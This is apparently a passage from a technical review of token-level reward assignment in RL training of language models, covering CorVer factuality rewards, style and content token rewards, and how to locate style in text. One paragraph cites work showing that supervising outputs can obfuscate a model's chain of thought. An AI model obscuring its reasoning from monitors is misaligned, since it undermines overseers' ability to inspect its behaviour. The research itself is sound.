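The measured benefit was small. On four benchmarks of general and academic knowledge, a model rewarded only for correct final answers averaged 66.25. Adding the criteria as a single score raised the average to 67.74. Standardizing the criteria separately and limiting their credit to the supporting sentences raised it to 68.04. Tian and colleagues note that this last gain of 0.30 points combines the effects of both changes.

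*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests local rewards on factual questions. Its method, CorVer, scores each sentence by how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. In a check of 700 sentences, 24 percent of those whose pair never appeared together were correct, compared with 81 percent of those whose pair appeared together at least 20 times. CorVer gives each sentence's reward to the tokens in that sentence, and gives the rewards for a correct final answer and proper formatting to every token.

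Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with the sentence rewards, without them, and with their average applied to the whole response.

| Rewards | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 59.6% | 39.8% | 20.1% | 2.7% | 40.5% |
| Plus sentence rewards, averaged over the response | 63.5% | 43.9% | 24.7% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| Plus sentence rewards, each on its own sentence | 66.2% | 45.5% | 26.3% | 3.9% | 46.8% |

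Averaging the rewards raised accuracy by 2.9 points across the five tests, and assigning them to their own sentences added another 2.2. Both versions used the same source of information, so the second gain comes from assigning the rewards to the right sentences. This is one of the stronger results in favour of giving a reward its own tokens, although it covers only one model. CorVer also has the advantage that its verifier already scores each sentence separately, which most style rewards do not.

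A reward aimed at the final answer can also change the written reasoning, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a poster at ICLR 2026. Assigning a reward to the answer's tokens therefore does not confine its effects to those tokens.

### Early token rewards for style

Researchers assigned style and content rewards to separate tokens before GRPO existed. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022) trained models to switch reviews between positive and negative, and sentences between formal and informal. They marked the words that carried style using a style classifier's attention scores, which indicate how much each word influenced the classifier's decision.

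Only the marked words received the style reward, and only the other words received the reward for preserving the original sentence's content. Every word also received a fluency reward. Separating the style and content rewards prevented a conflict, because changing "delicious" to "bland" is necessary for the new style but would count as a loss of content.

Human evaluators counted an output as successful if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for style, content and fluency.

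| Method | Reviews | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24% | 13% |
| Rewards estimated by completing the sentence repeatedly | 29% | 17% |
| Token rewards, graded by attention score | 42% | 37% |
| Token rewards, with a strict division | 48% | 40% |

The strict division beat the graded version, in which every word received some of both rewards. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that most words in these sentences belong clearly to either style or content. The sentences were short, averaging 8 words in the reviews and 13 in the formality data, and "style" included whether a review was positive, which most people would consider part of its meaning. Style was easier to locate in the reviews, where a rewrite required changing 23 percent of the words, compared with 39 percent for a change in formality.

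### Does style have a location?

The methods work best for style requirements that concern a particular piece of text. A title or closing phrase has an obvious location, as does a forbidden word when it appears. Bullet points are harder because the list may cover most of the response, in which case replay gives nearly the same weights as uniform credit.

Tone and length may not belong to any particular tokens. The annotation rules in *Rubrics to Tokens* classify both as global, which makes every token relevant. A token gains credit only if it is more relevant than the others, so after standardization, tone and length affect the advantage of the whole response but not how credit is divided among its tokens. This works only if the discriminator gives every token the same relevance. If its estimates vary between 0.98 and 0.99, dividing by their standard deviation turns those meaningless differences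 into large ones.

However, calling a reward global only means that a grader has to read the whole response to score it. The score can still depend mostly on a few tokens. For example, a polite opening can account for most of the tone reward, and the word "wait" can determine the length. The label doesn't identify these tokens, but sampling continuations from different positions could.

Replay might find some of them too. For tone, the text block could be an instruction such as "The reply should sound warm", and removing it would change the predictions mainly where the policy chooses between warmer and cooler wording. If a friendly opening already ensures that the rest of the reply will be warm, the change should be largest in the opening. Zhai and colleagues expect the method to work for any reward with checkable information, including rubric items, but they tested it only with rewards that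 a program can check. They list rewards that depend on a model's judgement as future work.

Another problem arises when a model grades style, because its scores may depend on things the written criterion doesn't mention, while replay assigns credit based on the criterion. For example, if a warmth grader also gives longer replies higher scores, some of the differences in its scores will come from length, but replay will assign the credit to warm words. The update will then reinforce warm wording in long replies, whether or not that wording affected the score. This error should mostly average out when length and warmth are unrelated, but not when the policy tends to be warmer in its longer replies.

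MRTPO assigns length credit uniformly across tokens because a simple token count gives the policy no text to read. Other rewards in the same response can still have their own token weights. A correct answer that runs over its limit would then get extra credit at the tokens that made it correct, and a small, equal length penalty on every token. The useful steps would be penalized too, but their total advantage is more likely to stay positive if they have high task weights.
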